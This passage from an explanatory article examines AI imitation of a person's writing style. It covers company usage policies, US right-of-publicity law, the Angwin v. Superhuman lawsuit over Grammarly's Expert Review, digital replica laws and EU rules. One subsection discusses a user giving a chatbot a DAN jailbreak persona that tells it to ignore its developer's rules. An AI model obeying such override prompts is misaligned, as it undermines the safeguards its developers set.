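All three policies clearly forbid the fraudulent message from "Neil", but not Joan's drafts of her own emails. Dev's use of her style under his own name doesn't appear to break the impersonation rules, although uploading her private messages could break the privacy rules. The newsletter's parody fits Anthropic's exception, and it falls outside Google's rule because it isn't deceptive.

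Anthropic also requires any consumer-facing chatbot or agent that communicates directly with outsiders to disclose that it is an AI, either in the interface or at the start of each session. If Joan's double wrote to customers by itself, it would have to say it was an AI, however well it imitated her. A new section of the policy also forbids building tools for "scaled impersonation", along with fake reviews and networks of fake accounts. Most of that section brings together older rules, according to the company's October announcement.

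#### Using a jailbreak persona for a harmless email

It is less clear whether Joan would break the rules by giving a chatbot a DAN prompt to get a blunter email. Anthropic forbids users to bypass a product's restrictions intentionally, and its examples concern instructions to produce harmful outputs. Google gives the example of manipulating a model to contravene its policies. A blunt email about the fire inspector is neither harmful nor against Google's policies. But the prompt instructs the model to ignore its developer's rules, and a system for detecting jailbreaks might react to that before anyone considered why she used it.

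She could lose more from the penalties than she would gain from the email. OpenAI can withdraw access to its services, and Anthropic can warn, slow down, suspend or ban a user. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers to find violations, according to its help page on enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Repeated violations can lead to restrictions on the user's whole Google account, which for many people includes their email. Google and OpenAI both let users appeal.

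These policies make casual impersonation harder, but a determined fraudster can avoid them by running an open model, such as the Llama from the chats with friends, on their own computer, where no company sees what it writes.

### What the law protects

Courts can punish the fraudster who writes as Neil without a special law, because obtaining money by deception is already a crime. A forged letter that damages someone's reputation may also be defamatory. Laws about identity matter more when a company has used a person's identity without permission but nobody has lost money.

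In the United States, the main protection is the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. It comes from state law, so it varies. The complaint in *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) sets out the rules in two important states. New York requires written consent before anyone uses a living person's "name, portrait, picture, likeness, or voice" for advertising or trade. In California, a person who sues under the common law, which comes from court decisions, has to show four things:

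- the defendant used the person's identity
- the defendant took the person's name or likeness for its own advantage
- the person did not consent
- the person suffered an injury

Neither list mentions writing style, and copyright protects the particular words of a text rather than its style. A model that reproduces whole sentences, as Gemini did with the Amazon reviews, could raise a copyright question that a looser imitation would not. Joan would have little chance of stopping a stranger from copying only her style of three brisk sentences with a dry remark in the second.

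This makes sense because writers learn by imitating one another, and many share the same habits. A right to own short sentences and dry jokes would restrict Neil and thousands of others who acquired those habits legitimately. A name identifies one person much more clearly than a style does, so the law can protect it while restricting other people less.

#### Grammarly's Expert Review

A lawsuit over the writing program Grammarly shows why it matters whether an imitation uses a real person's name. In August 2025, Grammarly introduced Expert Review, which gave paying users comments on their writing and linked those comments to well-known people, including the novelist Stephen King and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* reports that the experts also included dead people and lesser-known academics.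 None of the named experts appears to have given permission.

The investigative journalist Julia Angwin found out from another journalist's article that she was one of them. On 11 March 2026, she sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in a federal court in New York, and asked to represent everyone in the United States whose name the company had used without consent. According to the complaint, the program told users it was "applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and put her name beside suggestions such as "Sharpen the opening". Gizmodo reported that Grammarly withdrew the feature the day she sued.

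Grammarly told users who clicked on a comment that it was "inspired" by the expert. Angwin argues that the company designed the tool to make users think she had given the advice, or was at least connected with it. She also says the program may have drawn the wrong conclusions from her work. A user who got a bad grade after following its advice might blame her. Users may gather from "inspired" that she didn't write the comment, but they can't tell from it whether she agreed to be involved.

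These are Angwin's allegations, and the court, with Judge John G. Koeltl presiding, has to decide whether they are true and whether the law covers them. Law360's case page, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed no ruling as of June 2026. Even if she wins, the decision may not protect anyone's style, because Expert Review gave advice under her name but did not try to write like her. A claim based on the use of her name would be much harder to make if a program had learned the same advice from her articles and offered it without a name.

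#### Digital replicas

Newer American laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made copies of a person, also concentrate on voice and appearance. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's name, photograph, likeness and voice, including a simulation of the voice. California passed two laws the same year on replicas of performers, one about contracts and one about performers who have died.

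Musicians and their heirs are now testing how far such rights reach. Elvis Presley's rights holders have sued the AI music company Suno, partly under the ELVIS Act, according to Entangled Text's *Elvis rights holders and Eminem's publisher file separate* (2026). In a separate case, the singer Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. But a singer's voice can be recognised within seconds, so success in these cases wouldn't necessarily help someone whose emails a program had imitated.

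The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and visual likeness, but would not cover prose style. In 2024, the US Copyright Office called for a federal law on digital replicas but advised against extending it to artistic style.

#### European rules

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, mainly requires disclosure. It defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content, so an email that imitates someone isn't one, however convincing. Publishers must disclose that text is AI-generated if it informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That rule doesn't cover Joan's email to Tom either. Developers must also make sure that people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless this is obvious. This requirement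 could apply to a double that answers Tom by itself.

European data protection law may give Joan more help. Her emails count as personal data if they identify her, so an employer that wants to build a double from them needs a legal basis for using them. The law exempts purely personal activities, such as imitating a friend for a private joke. It protects Joan's messages because they are information about her, whether or not her writing style is recognisable, so an employer could break the law even if the double sounds nothing like her.
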